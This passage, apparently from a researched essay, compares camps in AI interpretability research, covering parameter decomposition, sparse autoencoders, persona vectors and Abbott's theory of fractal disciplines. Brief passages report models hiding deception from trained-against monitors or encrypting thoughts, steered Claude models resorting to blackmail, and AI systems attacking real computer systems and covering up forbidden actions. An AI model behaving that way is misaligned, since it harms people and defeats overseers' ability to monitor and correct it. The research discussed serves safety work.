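A reader who works on parameter decomposition replied to Drori that they had seen the same problem. Anyone who can delete enough nodes from a large network can get almost any result by choosing deletions whose effects cancel out. The reader recommended letting an adversary choose which unused nodes to delete. If the circuit is real, none of the adversary's choices should change the result much.

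Parameter decomposition is a second ambitious route, and unlike sparse training it works on models that already exist. SAEs and transcoders break down a network's activations, whereas parameter decomposition breaks down its weights. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces called subcomponents:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activations lie along one direction, v, and writes another direction, u, scaled by that amount. Suppose v is (0.6, 0.8) and u is (2, 0). If the activations are (3, 4), the subcomponent reads 5 and writes (10, 0). If they are (4, −3), it reads 0 and writes nothing, so a researcher could remove it for this input without changing the output.

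*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) was the first paper to apply this approach to a full language model, though a small one, with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method trains the subcomponents to add up to the original weights while using as few as possible on any one input. A second network estimates how much each subcomponent matters for each word, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method may weaken or remove the unimportant ones in any combination, and an adversary searches for the combinations that do the most damage. If two subcomponents cancel each other out, removing both is harmless but removing one is not, so the method has to count both as important.

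Splitting the model's 24 weight matrices produced about 10,000 subcomponents that were in use, and an average of 205 of them mattered for each word. The researchers then measured how well the model predicted text with only some of its subcomponents. In the table, a lower error is better, and the last column gives the point in training when the original model had done equally well.

| What the model kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
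|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important subcomponents, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Subcomponents with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Subcomponents with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The important subcomponents alone therefore give a model about as good as the original was early in its training. The adversary could do much more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far it could push the model's predictions from the original ones, where 0 means no difference. The difference was 0.83 after 20 rounds of searching and 25.3 after 160. The decomposition is not robust to a strong adversary, though the researchers don't think it should be completely robust. Drori's commenter gave one reason, that an adversary with enough freedom can exploit random noise to break even a faithful circuit.

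The method has some advantages over transcoders. It can explain attention, which attribution graphs leave out. For example, the researchers found a group of subcomponents, spread over several attention heads, that detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is". They also used their understanding of the weights to manually edit the part of the model that predicts emotions, and the model changed as they expected. With the same number of active parts, the decomposition reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. That advantage disappeared when both methods had the same training objective, although the transcoders still did worse on objectives they had not been trained on.

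### What would count as full understanding?

In reply to Gao's essay, a commenter asked what the ambitious programme was trying to achieve. If the goal is for a person to be able to answer any question about a model, it is unattainable, because models absorb more detail from the world than anyone can hold in mind. Giving the person plenty of time to look up the answer to one question doesn't help much, because to be certain of the answer, they would still have to rule out a hidden structure elsewhere in the model that made it wrong.

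The programme could settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods but fall short of proof. The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but it was hard in practice because of self-repair and attention heads that work against the right answer, both of which occur in the indirect-object circuit. The commenter also saw no reason to call the programme ambitious rather than pragmatic if its goal is only more reliable answers. Still, the commenter liked most of the research and thought much of it more likely than pragmatic work to apply to future systems.

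This objection is strong against the slogan of full understanding but weaker against the research itself. Mean ablation, causal scrubbing and adversarial tests measure how much of a model an explanation accounts for, and researchers can increase that amount without ever explaining the whole model. The two camps would still disagree about whether an explanation is worth having before it helps with a task.

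Christopher Potts of Stanford argued that neural networks, though complex, should be easier to understand than living things, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. Complexity does not discourage biologists, and he thought AI researchers should be as ambitious. Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, added in the company's *On Optimism for Interpretability* that researchers can measure everything in a network and repeat any experiment as often as they like. Ho also estimated that fewer than 150 people in the world worked on interpretability full-time, so little had been tried. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has a commercial reason for optimism.

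Even tiny networks have been hard to understand, despite perfect access to them. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that researches the theory of AI safety, responded to the debate by releasing *AlgZoo*, a set of models with 8 to 1,408 parameters. Some of these models find the second-largest number in a sequence. ARC wants to derive a model's accuracy from its weights rather than by running it on many examples. For a model with 10 parameters, its researchers calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, which matched the measured rate. They more or less fully understood a model with 32 parameters. For a model with 432, they worked out what several neurons do, but couldn't use this to estimate its accuracy as well as random testing does with the same amount of computation.

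ARC's standard is far stricter than the one Bushnaq and colleagues used for a model with 67 million parameters, which is why the two results can look so different. ARC's standard also avoids the objection about human memory, because a computer could do the whole calculation. For the same reason, ARC doubts that "interpretability" is the right name for its approach.

### The ceiling on partial methods

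Another commenter defended ambitious work by arguing that pragmatic methods are limited. Such methods usually find a warning signal inside a model, such as activity along a direction for deception, and then try to reduce it. But if developers train a model to reduce the signal, they also reward it for hiding the deception. They can slow this down, for instance by using the signal only to choose between training methods, but the incentive remains. Someone who understood the cause of the deception could correct it directly, which might be harder for the model to evade. A further reply warned that a sufficiently capable model might encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them.

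The argument about incentives is plausible, but the higher ceiling for full understanding has not been demonstrated. Nobody has used a complete explanation to remove deception from a large model, and an ambitious method, too, might stop working if developers trained against it. The commenter claimed the higher ceiling only if the work succeeds in time, and thought this possible because AGI might be more than a few years away and AI could do much of the labour. On this view, a programme is promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, even if its present results look very limited.

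Amodei worried that powerful AI would arrive before researchers could interpret it well. He wanted the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI, a check that would reliably find a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, as well as weaknesses attackers could exploit. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on reaching this within 5 to 10 years, but he also thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. To gain time, he proposed more investment in interpretability, rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, and export controls on chips. He thought the export controls could give democracies a lead of a year or two, which they could use to work on safety.

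Anthropic's target was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. This is ambitious in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't require full understanding, just as a doctor can read a scan without knowing what every cell does. Amodei's essay therefore supports the pragmatic camp almost as much as it supports Gao's, and his company's interpretability team has since moved towards work that produces results sooner.

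Potts argued more broadly that understanding models has practical benefits. The discovery of induction heads, for example, led to better designs for state space models, an alternative to transformers. But he conceded that in August 2025 he still had no success story for safety. When an update made ChatGPT extremely flattering to its users that spring, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the instructions. As far as the public knew, nobody had needed to analyse the model's circuits to find or fix the problem. Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 came closer to the safety success Potts was looking for.

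Potts wrote that if he had to stake his livelihood on judging whether a model was safe, he would rely for now on large teams of people and AIs trying to make it misbehave. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expected those tests to start failing as the stakes rose.

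## Do the same oppositions reappear inside each camp?

Some disputes inside the camps resemble the larger ones between them, but most concern something else. In the larger disputes, bottom-up and top-down researchers disagree about the unit of analysis an explanation should start from, while ambitious and pragmatic researchers disagree about how much understanding they need and what they need it for.

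### One opposition or two?

Researchers who study the same unit can have different aims. Some may trace the attention heads that help a model name Paris as the capital of France because they want a complete account of the model, while others may only want to fix a model that wrongly answers "Lyon". Similarly, the search for a direction for truth may be part of a study of how the model represents truth, or just a way to build a lie detector.

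In Abbott's terms, a field that divides first by unit and then by aim is a hierarchy, not a fractal, because the principle of division changes between levels. Both sides of a fractal should also divide, but the argument of December 2025 was mostly among people who had done mechanistic work. Top-down researchers had no matching dispute about whether to seek a complete account. Zou and colleagues had already written that circuits were unlikely to explain networks fully "even in principle".

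A different opposition, between understanding and use, might still run through both splits. Abbott names pure versus applied as one of dozens of fractal distinctions in the social sciences, and illustrates the idea with Immanuel Kant, who separated pure reason, which gives knowledge of nature, from practical reason, which governs free action, and then repeated the distinction on each side. Within pure reason, natural science is the pure part, and statecraft, which applies rules about how people tend to behave, is the practical part. Within practical reason, the pure part is the set of limits everyone must accept if all are to be free, which Abbott equates with law, and the practical part is free action itself.

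If understanding versus use is the opposition that recurs, it should have divided interpretability in 2023 as well as in 2025, and there is some evidence that it did. In 2023, Zou and colleagues wrote that mechanistic researchers hoped to eventually understand networks well enough to make them safer, and that representation engineering could address many parts of this goal "today". The DeepMind team gave a similar reason in 2025 for dropping complete reverse-engineering.

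But Zou and colleagues also called for a "cognitive science of AI" and wanted to study representations on their own terms. They cited chess-playing networks that had acquired human chess concepts and image models that had learned to pick out the parts of an object. Neither example has an obvious safety use. Their claim about circuits concerned how networks work, so someone with no interest in applications could have taken either side. Usefulness was therefore one argument among several in 2023 and became the main point in dispute only in 2025. This differs from Abbott's pattern, in which the same choice separates the sides each time.

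### Projects sorted by unit and aim

The table sorts some projects by both distinctions. A project counts as aiming at understanding if its researchers judge it mainly by how accurate or complete their explanation is, and as aiming at use if they judge it mainly by a result outside interpretability, such as a safer model or a reliable warning.

| | Understanding | Use |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanisms** | The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small; weight-sparse transformers; parameter decomposition | ROME, which located where a model stores facts in order to edit them; the attribution graph that helped to diagnose Claude's answer with the rigged calculator |
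| **Representations** | Features that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't | Honesty vectors; steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from the idea of a test; removing directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning |

Some of these placements are debatable. The features for familiar people and things came from open-ended research on why models make things up, but Nanda and colleagues now value them more as evidence that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can discover things than for what they revealed about that question.

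Most of the best-known projects combine mechanisms with understanding, or representations with use, so the two distinctions seem to occur together, as Abbott found with the six oppositions in sociology. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety estimated that reverse-engineering alone occupied the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time researchers in 2025, but nobody seems to have made a comparable count for the other combinations.

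The bundle has a practical explanation here. A researcher can find a direction in an afternoon, but a circuit takes much longer, so someone who needs a result soon will usually choose the direction. If circuits became quick to find, pragmatic researchers should start to use them. Nanda and colleagues say as much when they advise anyone who already has trained transcoders and can easily generate attribution graphs to treat the graphs as a standard tool.

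Ambitious researchers study more than circuits. Gao's list of promising approaches includes computational mechanics, which might explain the geometry of a model's representations of its beliefs, and singular learning theory, a mathematical theory that might explain how models generalise to new data.

The DeepMind team's shutdown investigation doesn't fit anywhere in the table, because the team never examined any part of the network. The argument about aims therefore applies to work that the argument about units doesn't cover, which is another reason to treat the two arguments as separate.

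### Reading and control

Zou and colleagues divided their own programme into reading, which locates a representation, and control, which changes it. They also used this division to distinguish their programme from closely related work on "activation engineering", in which researchers were already adding vectors to the activations of trained models. Zou and colleagues wrote that they wanted insights from both reading and control, and were also introducing ways to train a model's representations.

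The distinction between reading and control doesn't closely match the one between understanding and use. A company that reads activations to catch lies has a practical purpose, and a scientist who steers a model to check whether a direction matters is testing an explanation. Reading and control are closer to observing a network and intervening in it, a distinction bottom-up researchers also face. The same people usually do both reading and control, so the two have not produced rival camps.

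The unit of analysis is a better candidate for an opposition that reappears within top-down work. A steering vector isolates one concept, whereas a natural language autoencoder describes as much of an activation as it can. Researchers could disagree about whether to start with single concepts or whole activations, but so far they have combined the two. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned edited descriptions into steering vectors.

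### Neurons or learned features

Bottom-up researchers disagree about which unit to study. Cammarata describes two approaches to mechanistic interpretability. One is to study the network's own neurons and circuits, watching data flow through them and testing explanations with large numbers of experiments run by AI agents. The other is to start from a list of hypothesised features and try to extract them all, usually by training a second model, such as an SAE, and studying that instead. Cammarata argues for going back to the neurons, and reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

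This is the closest thing to a fractal distinction inside the camps. An SAE feature is a pattern across many neurons, much like the population activity that Hopfieldian neuroscientists study, and a researcher who begins with a list of expected features is working partly from the top down. On that view, the bottom-up camp contains a more bottom-up group that starts from neurons and a more top-down group that starts from patterns. This split fits the definition as it stands, because both disputes are about whether to start from the network's given parts or from patterns spread across them.

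The way the dispute arose fits Abbott's account less well. Mechanistic researchers turned to SAEs because superposition seemed to leave them no alternative, not because they had defeated top-down researchers and inherited their problems. Cammarata changed position after experiments on improved image networks. No one had forgotten the older approach either, since Cammarata had helped to found it. The outcome may affect more than theory. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire.

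### Scale and rigour

Ambitious researchers also have to choose between large models and rigorous explanations. Gao describes Anthropic's circuit tracing as a form of ambitious interpretability that gives up some rigour to work on leading models. His own team made the opposite choice and trained small models whose circuits it could explain much more fully. He hopes researchers can learn from an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, how to make GPT-2 interpretable, and then continue to larger models. A commenter on his essay wanted to start with one-layer models and understand them fully before moving to two layers and then four.

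This partly repeats the dispute between ambitious and pragmatic researchers. The circuit-tracing team accepted an incomplete account so that it could work on a commercial model, as a pragmatic researcher might. But both teams judge their explanations by how faithful they are to the model, whereas a pragmatic researcher would judge them by what people could do with them. Gao counts both approaches as ambitious and wants the field to pursue both.

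Another commenter, a mathematician, asked whether researchers might find a mechanistic explanation for every small region of the data and still have no single explanation for the whole model. An attribution graph explains one prompt, so even a vast collection of graphs might never provide a full understanding of the model. If so, scale and rigour would lead to different kinds of knowledge that better methods wouldn't bring together, and this division of labour could become a real disagreement.

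### Curiosity among the pragmatists

Nanda and colleagues divide pragmatic projects into focused and exploratory ones. In a focused project, researchers choose a proxy task at the start and keep working on it. In an exploratory project, they follow their curiosity in a setting where useful findings seem likely, such as a model that reasons at length. They then look for a task to check what they found. The team tries to decide within two weeks whether an exploration is worth continuing, and advises others to extend the deadline at most once.

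In an exploratory project supervised by the team, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what models learn when developers train them to reason. They measured how much a reasoning model's predictions differed at each word from those of the base model it came from. The large differences came mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model reconsiders. When they gave the base model the word "Wait" and let it continue, it reconsidered fairly well.

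They therefore suspected that the base model could already backtrack, and that training had mainly taught it when to do so. To test this, they had the base model generate the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when a steering vector should make the base model backtrack. This hybrid recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage. The result is good evidence for the hypothesis because the researchers had specified in advance what the base model lacked and added little else.

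Nanda and colleagues want such tests to avoid interpretability terms. They would be more convinced by a finding that steering with a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail than by a finding that an SAE feature affects the model and seems, from its examples, to represent awareness of being tested. The second finding depends on someone's interpretation of the feature, while anyone can check how often a model resorts to blackmail.

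Members of the pragmatic camp also distinguish projects that contribute a method from projects that contribute understanding. This distinction is separate from the one between focused and exploratory work. Debugging a known safety problem is focused work that produces understanding, while exploratory work, such as trawling through data, may produce a new method. The opposition between understanding and use therefore reappears inside the pragmatic camp.

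Nanda and colleagues think most contributions relevant to safety are currently methods, because facts about today's models may not hold for very different future ones. Gao shares this worry but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that researchers need to know why a method works. They disagree partly about what carries over from one generation of models to the next, which researchers could test by trying old methods and explanations on new models.

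### Jack Lindsey's approach

Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic relies more on curiosity than the DeepMind team does. Nanda and colleagues, who discussed the approach with Lindsey, write that the group picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries features, probes, steering and half-written answers until it works out what is happening. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but not especially helpful before then, and is wary of focusing on them too much.

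The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model resorted to blackmail more often. The blackmail rate would have been a bad target to optimise, because researchers could have raised it simply by making the model behave worse. The only proper target was how well the steering suppressed the idea of a test, but even that was not precise enough, because many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without causing any blackmail. The group had to keep exploring to understand how these vectors differed from the ones that did cause it.

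Nanda and colleagues admire the results but don't recommend the approach to most readers. They attribute the group's success partly to good judgement about which leads to follow and partly to access. Lindsey's group is among the first to study the internals of each new Claude model and can read private training transcripts, so almost any exploration has a good chance of finding something new. A student with an older public model is less likely to find something new and has more need of a deadline. Researchers who fully agreed on the value of understanding could still divide this way if they had unequal access.

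By December 2026, the group's stated priorities had moved closer to DeepMind's. Lindsey's update describes three kinds of current work: monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they don't put into words, tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes, and basic research on how models think and generalise. The team expects much of this work to affect safety within 18 months, a far shorter period than the ten years DeepMind's team allowed itself.

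One reason Lindsey gives for the change is the concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less of their thinking. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. After such incidents, investigators need to know what the model was thinking and what in its situation influenced the decision. Lindsey is also concerned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

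These practical reasons lead back to questions about understanding, because an investigator who can stop a behaviour without explaining it hasn't finished the investigation. Full understanding is no longer the team's primary focus, but its new work requires correct explanations of particular events. The team has also broadened the range of units it studies, since the update mentions new research on models' cognition "at different levels of abstraction".

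### Directions in mechanistic hands

Abbott calls a winning side's takeover of the losers' concerns "remapping", and the best candidate here is mechanistic teams' adoption of concept directions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi, Lindsey and colleagues found directions for character traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Their program takes only a trait's name and a short description. A language model writes contrasting instructions and test questions, and the program finds the direction by subtracting the average activations of answers without the trait from those of answers with it.

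The researchers borrowed most of this method. Zou and colleagues had also compared activations under contrasting instructions and used the resulting directions for both reading and control. Persona vectors are what Zou and colleagues had called reading vectors, applied to character traits. The automation was largely new, as were some of the uses. The vectors could flag training data likely to give a model an unwanted trait. More surprisingly, steering a model towards a bad trait during fine-tuning could stop it from acquiring the trait, apparently because the training no longer had to push the weights in that direction.

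Work on an "assistant" direction began with a vaguer question. Christina Lu, supervised by Lindsey, led a project that asked what the Assistant is, meaning the helpful character a chatbot normally plays. Nanda and colleagues report that the team tried many things for a month or two without a clear goal. The team eventually found that the direction along which the activations varied most seemed to measure how much the model resembled its usual assistant character. The team arrived at a practical test only after this finding. The test was whether holding the model near the assistant end of that direction would make it harder to jailbreak and less prone to odd flattery without reducing its abilities.

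Zou and colleagues had used the same statistical technique, principal component analysis, but they chose a concept such as honesty before looking for its direction. Lu's team compared many characters and used the analysis to find the main difference between them. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that limiting how far a model could drift from the assistant end reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks that asked it to play another character. The technique came from top-down research, while the open-ended question and the late search for a task were typical of Lindsey's group.

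Many of the same people worked on natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente's coauthors include Lindsey and Emmanuel Ameisen, who had led Anthropic's work on attribution graphs, and Subhash Kantamneni, who had tested SAEs on 113 data sets. AI agents given the new method investigated a deliberately misaligned model better than agents without it, sometimes with no access to the model's training data. Lindsey also helped improve Anthropic's Jacobian lens, whose purpose is close to what Zou and colleagues meant by reading.

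Mechanistic researchers certainly took up methods and questions associated with the other side. It is less clear that this was remapping. Nobody had defeated the top-down programme, and its methods were spreading because they worked and took few resources. The methods also grew out of ideas that both camps shared and that mechanistic researchers had helped develop. Zou and colleagues traced concept directions back to research on word vectors from 2013, and cited blog posts in which members of the AI safety community had already used difference vectors to counter flattery. The circuits researchers had themselves described features as directions in 2020.

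### Labels that move

The labels, however, do depend on the comparison, as Abbott would predict. Lindsey's group looks curiosity-driven beside the DeepMind team but pragmatic beside Gao's. Its attribution graphs are bottom-up compared with honesty vectors, but from Cammarata's position they describe a substitute for the network rather than the network itself.

The meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" shifts in the same way. Nanda and colleagues say their new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability, then dismiss the distinction as semantics. They care more about where people with mechanistic skills can do the most good. The Shallow Review lists Chris Olah, Leo Gao and the NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov together under reverse-engineering. It counts a survey of circuits research by Lindsey, Nanda and others among that category's outputs, and Nanda's pragmatic statement among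 its critiques.

Each side also claims to have the other's main strength. Gao defends ambitious work by saying it has good feedback loops, although the pragmatists left it for lack of them. Nanda's team defends proxy tasks by saying they can measure understanding. But each side defines these terms to suit its own approach. For Gao, feedback means a better score on a measure of faithfulness, which Nanda's team would not accept as progress unless it helped with a task.

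### Would any field look like this?

An observer can find pairs of this kind almost anywhere. Suppose every research project chose its side on each of six oppositions by tossing a coin. Two projects would agree on all six only (1/2)⁶ of the time, or once in 64. An observer who could pick whichever opposition fitted best would therefore find a contrast in 98 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for one who had to name the opposition in advance. Real choices aren't independent, but the example shows how much the result depends on the observer's freedom to choose.

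This freedom makes it easy to find reading versus control, scale versus rigour, and focused versus exploratory work in other fields. Medical researchers both measure diseases and treat them, economists choose between detailed studies of one town and rough studies of whole countries, and most laboratories have some members who follow a plan and others who pursue unexpected results. The split between pure and applied work is just as common. Some geneticists study how genes work and others breed crops, and ecologists and microbiologists divide similarly. By this standard biology would be a fractal field, but Abbott uses it as his example of ordinary differentiation.

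Finding a pair inside each camp is therefore weak evidence. Abbott's account also requires the two sides of a pair to fight over their difference, and in interpretability this happens in only some pairs. The argument over full understanding is a dispute about where people should direct their work, and Cammarata's case against SAEs is a similar dispute on a smaller scale. Most of the other pairs look like a division of labour among colleagues. Lindsey explained his methods to the DeepMind team for its pragmatic statement, and he and Nanda commented on drafts of Gao's reply.

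## Do the splits fit Abbott's theory better than rival explanations?

Abbott also made claims about how scarce resources, academic generations, rediscovery and the accumulation of knowledge help explain why fields split. Finding a suitable pair of opposites isn't enough to confirm these claims. Interpretability fits his predictions about resources and generations poorly, and those about rediscovery and accumulation only in part. The obvious rival explanation is that researchers followed the evidence. This explains why they gave up certain tools, but not why they still want different things from the field. Nobody seems to have applied Abbott's theory to interpretability in print, so all these judgments are inferences.

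### A growing field that kept arguing

Abbott expects an old opposition to return when money and jobs are scarce, and ordinary specialties to multiply when both are plentiful. Interpretability has far more of both than it had in 2020. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for a podcast in July 2025, said the field had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Anthropic's interpretability team estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability. For 2025, the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety put reverse-engineering alone at 100 to 200 full-time equivalents, although Eric Ho of Goodfire thought fewer than 150 people worked full-time on interpretability of any kind. These estimates differ in whom they count, but they all suggest growth.

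Papers and money increased too. Mechanistic interpretability reached 100 papers at three venues in 2025, after growing 3.7-fold, and more than 600 people attended that year's workshop. Charities had already given out millions of dollars in grants. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* (November 2026), OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire. That is an acquisition price, not a research budget, but it suggests that investors and AI developers were not short of money for this kind of work.

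Some of the growth led to ordinary specialisation, as Abbott would expect. Anthropic's team hired ten people during 2023 and had 17 members in April 2024. By then it had separate groups for dictionary learning (the method behind sparse autoencoders, or SAEs), attention and circuits, and was starting a smaller group to design models that would be easier to interpret. These groups divided the work by topic and had no evident quarrel with each other.

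But the field also had two public disputes about its direction while it was growing, and Abbott's scarcity condition makes disputes less likely during growth. A defender of the theory could reply that good posts were scarce even if money was not. Anthropic estimated that it alone had about a third of the positions, and only a few companies could offer access to a leading model's internals. If many qualified people competed for each post, a newcomer would have had a reason to attack the dominant approach. It is hard to tell whether competition was that strong without figures for applicants.

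But the people who broke with the dominant approach in 2025 already had such jobs. Nanda even thought mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other AI safety research. His team gave up SAE research because SAEs did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. The team was short of time and skilled people for other problems, which is a different kind of scarcity from a shortage of jobs. The growth figures therefore count only weakly against Abbott's explanation, because he said scarcity makes fractal cycles more likely, not that they require it.

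### Founders who changed their minds

In Abbott's cycle, founders launch an approach, their successors consolidate it and train students, and ambitious young scholars later move to the opposite side. That cycle should take longer than a doctorate, but the top-down programme got its name three and a half years after the circuits programme began. The pragmatic statement came just over two years later, and Nick Cammarata's return to neurons followed within another year.

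Careers may simply move faster in a young field, where a training programme can turn a newcomer into a researcher in months. A better test is who changed direction. Abbott expects newcomers to overturn what their elders built, but in interpretability several of the builders changed direction themselves:

| Researcher | Earlier work | Later direction | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Google DeepMind | Developing SAEs | Pragmatic work on safety problems | SAEs did poorly on practical tasks, and full understanding still seemed far off |
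| Leo Gao, OpenAI | Developing SAEs | Training models with few connections | Much simpler circuits |
| Lee Sharkey | Developing SAEs | Parameter decomposition | SAEs left basic problems unsolved |
| Jack Lindsey, Anthropic | Attribution graphs | Monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour | Current models misbehave, and their written reasoning may reveal less |
| Nick Cammarata, Goodfire | Circuits, then accepting superposition | Back to neurons | Experiments with improved image networks |

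*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (Sharkey, 2025) lists a 2022 report that Sharkey co-wrote among the works that brought sparse dictionary learning into mechanistic interpretability. It also cites 2024 papers in which Gao, Rajamanoharan and others tried to correct faults in SAEs. Rajamanoharan then co-wrote DeepMind's negative report of March 2025. Younger researchers took part in the pragmatic turn, but the DeepMind team supervised the people behind some of the best-known projects, so those people were hardly rebelling against the team.

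Abbott's claim that later users complicate an approach as it ages does fit. In 1997 he observed, on evidence he called limited but suggestive, that quantitative researchers add more and more variables to their equations as a literature gets older. Something similar happened with SAEs. Researchers found that the first versions underestimated the strength of features, split general features into narrow ones and missed others, and they responded with a series of modified designs. But this took about two years, and some of the people who modified SAEs also gave them up, so the fit with Abbott's generations is poor, even though the approach declined much as he described.

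### Ideas from next door

Interpretability researchers have rediscovered old ideas, as the NLP community complained. Sharkey traces many of these ideas further back, to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of how networks of simple units could produce thought. In 1959, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel worked out what neurons in the visual system respond to, much as interpretability researchers now collect the inputs that most activate an artificial neuron. Neuroscientists also burned or cooled parts of the brain to learn what they do, which resembles removing part of a network.

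According to Sharkey, interpretability research suffered because it overlooked earlier work in neuroscience. Neuroscientists had known, perhaps since 1998, that a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, which they call mixed selectivity. Interpretability researchers who expected one meaning per neuron treated the same finding in artificial networks as a crisis. They eventually adopted sparse dictionary learning, which was also well known in neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field had used a version of it in 1996.

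This rediscovery resembles Abbott's pattern but seems to have a different cause. In his account, the winners of a dispute rename the losers' ideas, and younger scholars then can't find the old versions. But neuroscience had not lost a dispute. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, published in different places and had not read the earlier work. Abbott notes that ordinary specialisation also creates opportunities for rediscovery, because a researcher can make a new contribution by bringing back something that an earlier division had left to another specialty. Rediscovery is therefore weak evidence for fractal splitting in a field that is also growing and specialising.

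The later splits show even less sign of forgetting. The pragmatists thanked people who had made the same arguments earlier, and Cammarata returned to an approach he had helped to found. Abbott is right that old ideas come back, but his explanation fits the separation between communities better than it fits the disputes of 2025 and 2026.

### Building on earlier results

The history of ROME, the 2022 method for editing facts in a language model, suggests that interpretability researchers have carried more from one dispute to the next than Abbott's account of the social sciences implies. If that account applied fully to interpretability, each side might build on its own results for a time, but the next dispute would begin roughly where the last one had.

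Researchers used an editing method called ROME to make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get there, the edited model gave train directions to Rome, so the change had consequences beyond the edited sentence. Later researchers found that the method could work by adding a very strong new association without removing the old one. If someone told the edited model "I love the Eiffel Tower" and then asked where Barack Obama was born, it could answer "Rome". Nanda told Wiblin that the original work was still good evidence that models draw connections between facts, but not that the old knowledge was gone. Researchers had kept one conclusion and rejected another. The correction matters in practice because someone who wants to release a model without dangerous knowledge needs to know whether that knowledge is gone or merely suppressed.

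A theory can also produce useful results even if it is wrong. In Anthropic's updates of April 2024, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, an invisible fluid that scientists once thought carried heat. Caloric doesn't exist, but Sadi Carnot used the theory in 1824 to work out principles of heat engines that engineers still use. Henighan hoped that work based on superposition could likewise improve safety and understanding even if the hypothesis proved false. This matters more now that Cammarata has challenged the hypothesis. The investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports Henighan's hope, because the SAE features it used affected the model's behaviour whether or not superposition correctly explains them.

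Researchers have made less progress on what to aim for. No experiment has forced one side to give up the goal of full understanding, or the other to give up its demand for practical results. They also have not agreed on some basic concepts. Sharkey complains that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature, although the whole approach depends on features. The field therefore resembles Abbott's picture of social science in one respect, since facts and methods accumulate while the most general starting points do not. This only partially supports his theory, because six years is a short time in which to expect agreement on those starting points.

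### How much did the evidence decide?

The strongest argument that researchers followed the evidence is that some of them tested a prediction and changed their plans. Nanda and colleagues had expected classifiers built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, and found this largely false. They also cite poor results on unlearning (making a model forget something). They think they would have struggled to reach any confident decision about SAEs without such tests. By July 2025, Nanda had gone from seeing interpretability as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

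But these results were decisive only for someone who thought SAEs should be useful for such tasks by then. An ambitious researcher could accept them and still ask whether SAEs, or something better, might eventually explain how a network works. *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post critical of the DeepMind team's approach, argues that task scores are a biased way to choose between methods. It says that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that don't have the same overhead, so task scores favor methods that do well on the task over methods that explain the model. The tests are a fair measure of usefulness, but they can't show that usefulness is the right standard.

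Researchers also drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. In January 2025, Lee Sharkey and Bilal Chughtai, both then at Apollo Research, were the contacts for the review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. By December, Chughtai had signed the DeepMind team's pragmatic statement, while Sharkey was still looking for a better way to take networks apart. Sharkey took DeepMind's negative results just as seriously, calling them "the straw that broke the camel's back" for the current approach. Two other co-authors of the review, Jack Lindsey and Joshua Batson, were at Anthropic, which published its attribution graphs the same month DeepMind's team announced it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

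Some positions came before the results. Dan Hendrycks was sceptical of mechanistic interpretability in 2021, and Stephen Casper was asking for practical results in early 2023. Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, given the day after the statement appeared, with the DeepMind team's favourite example, Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. He presented them as a case study that had influenced his thinking. But Anthropic released that model in September 2025, two months after he had said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. The tests may have strengthened his view or improved his plans, but they can't have started the change.

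### Deadlines, access and employers

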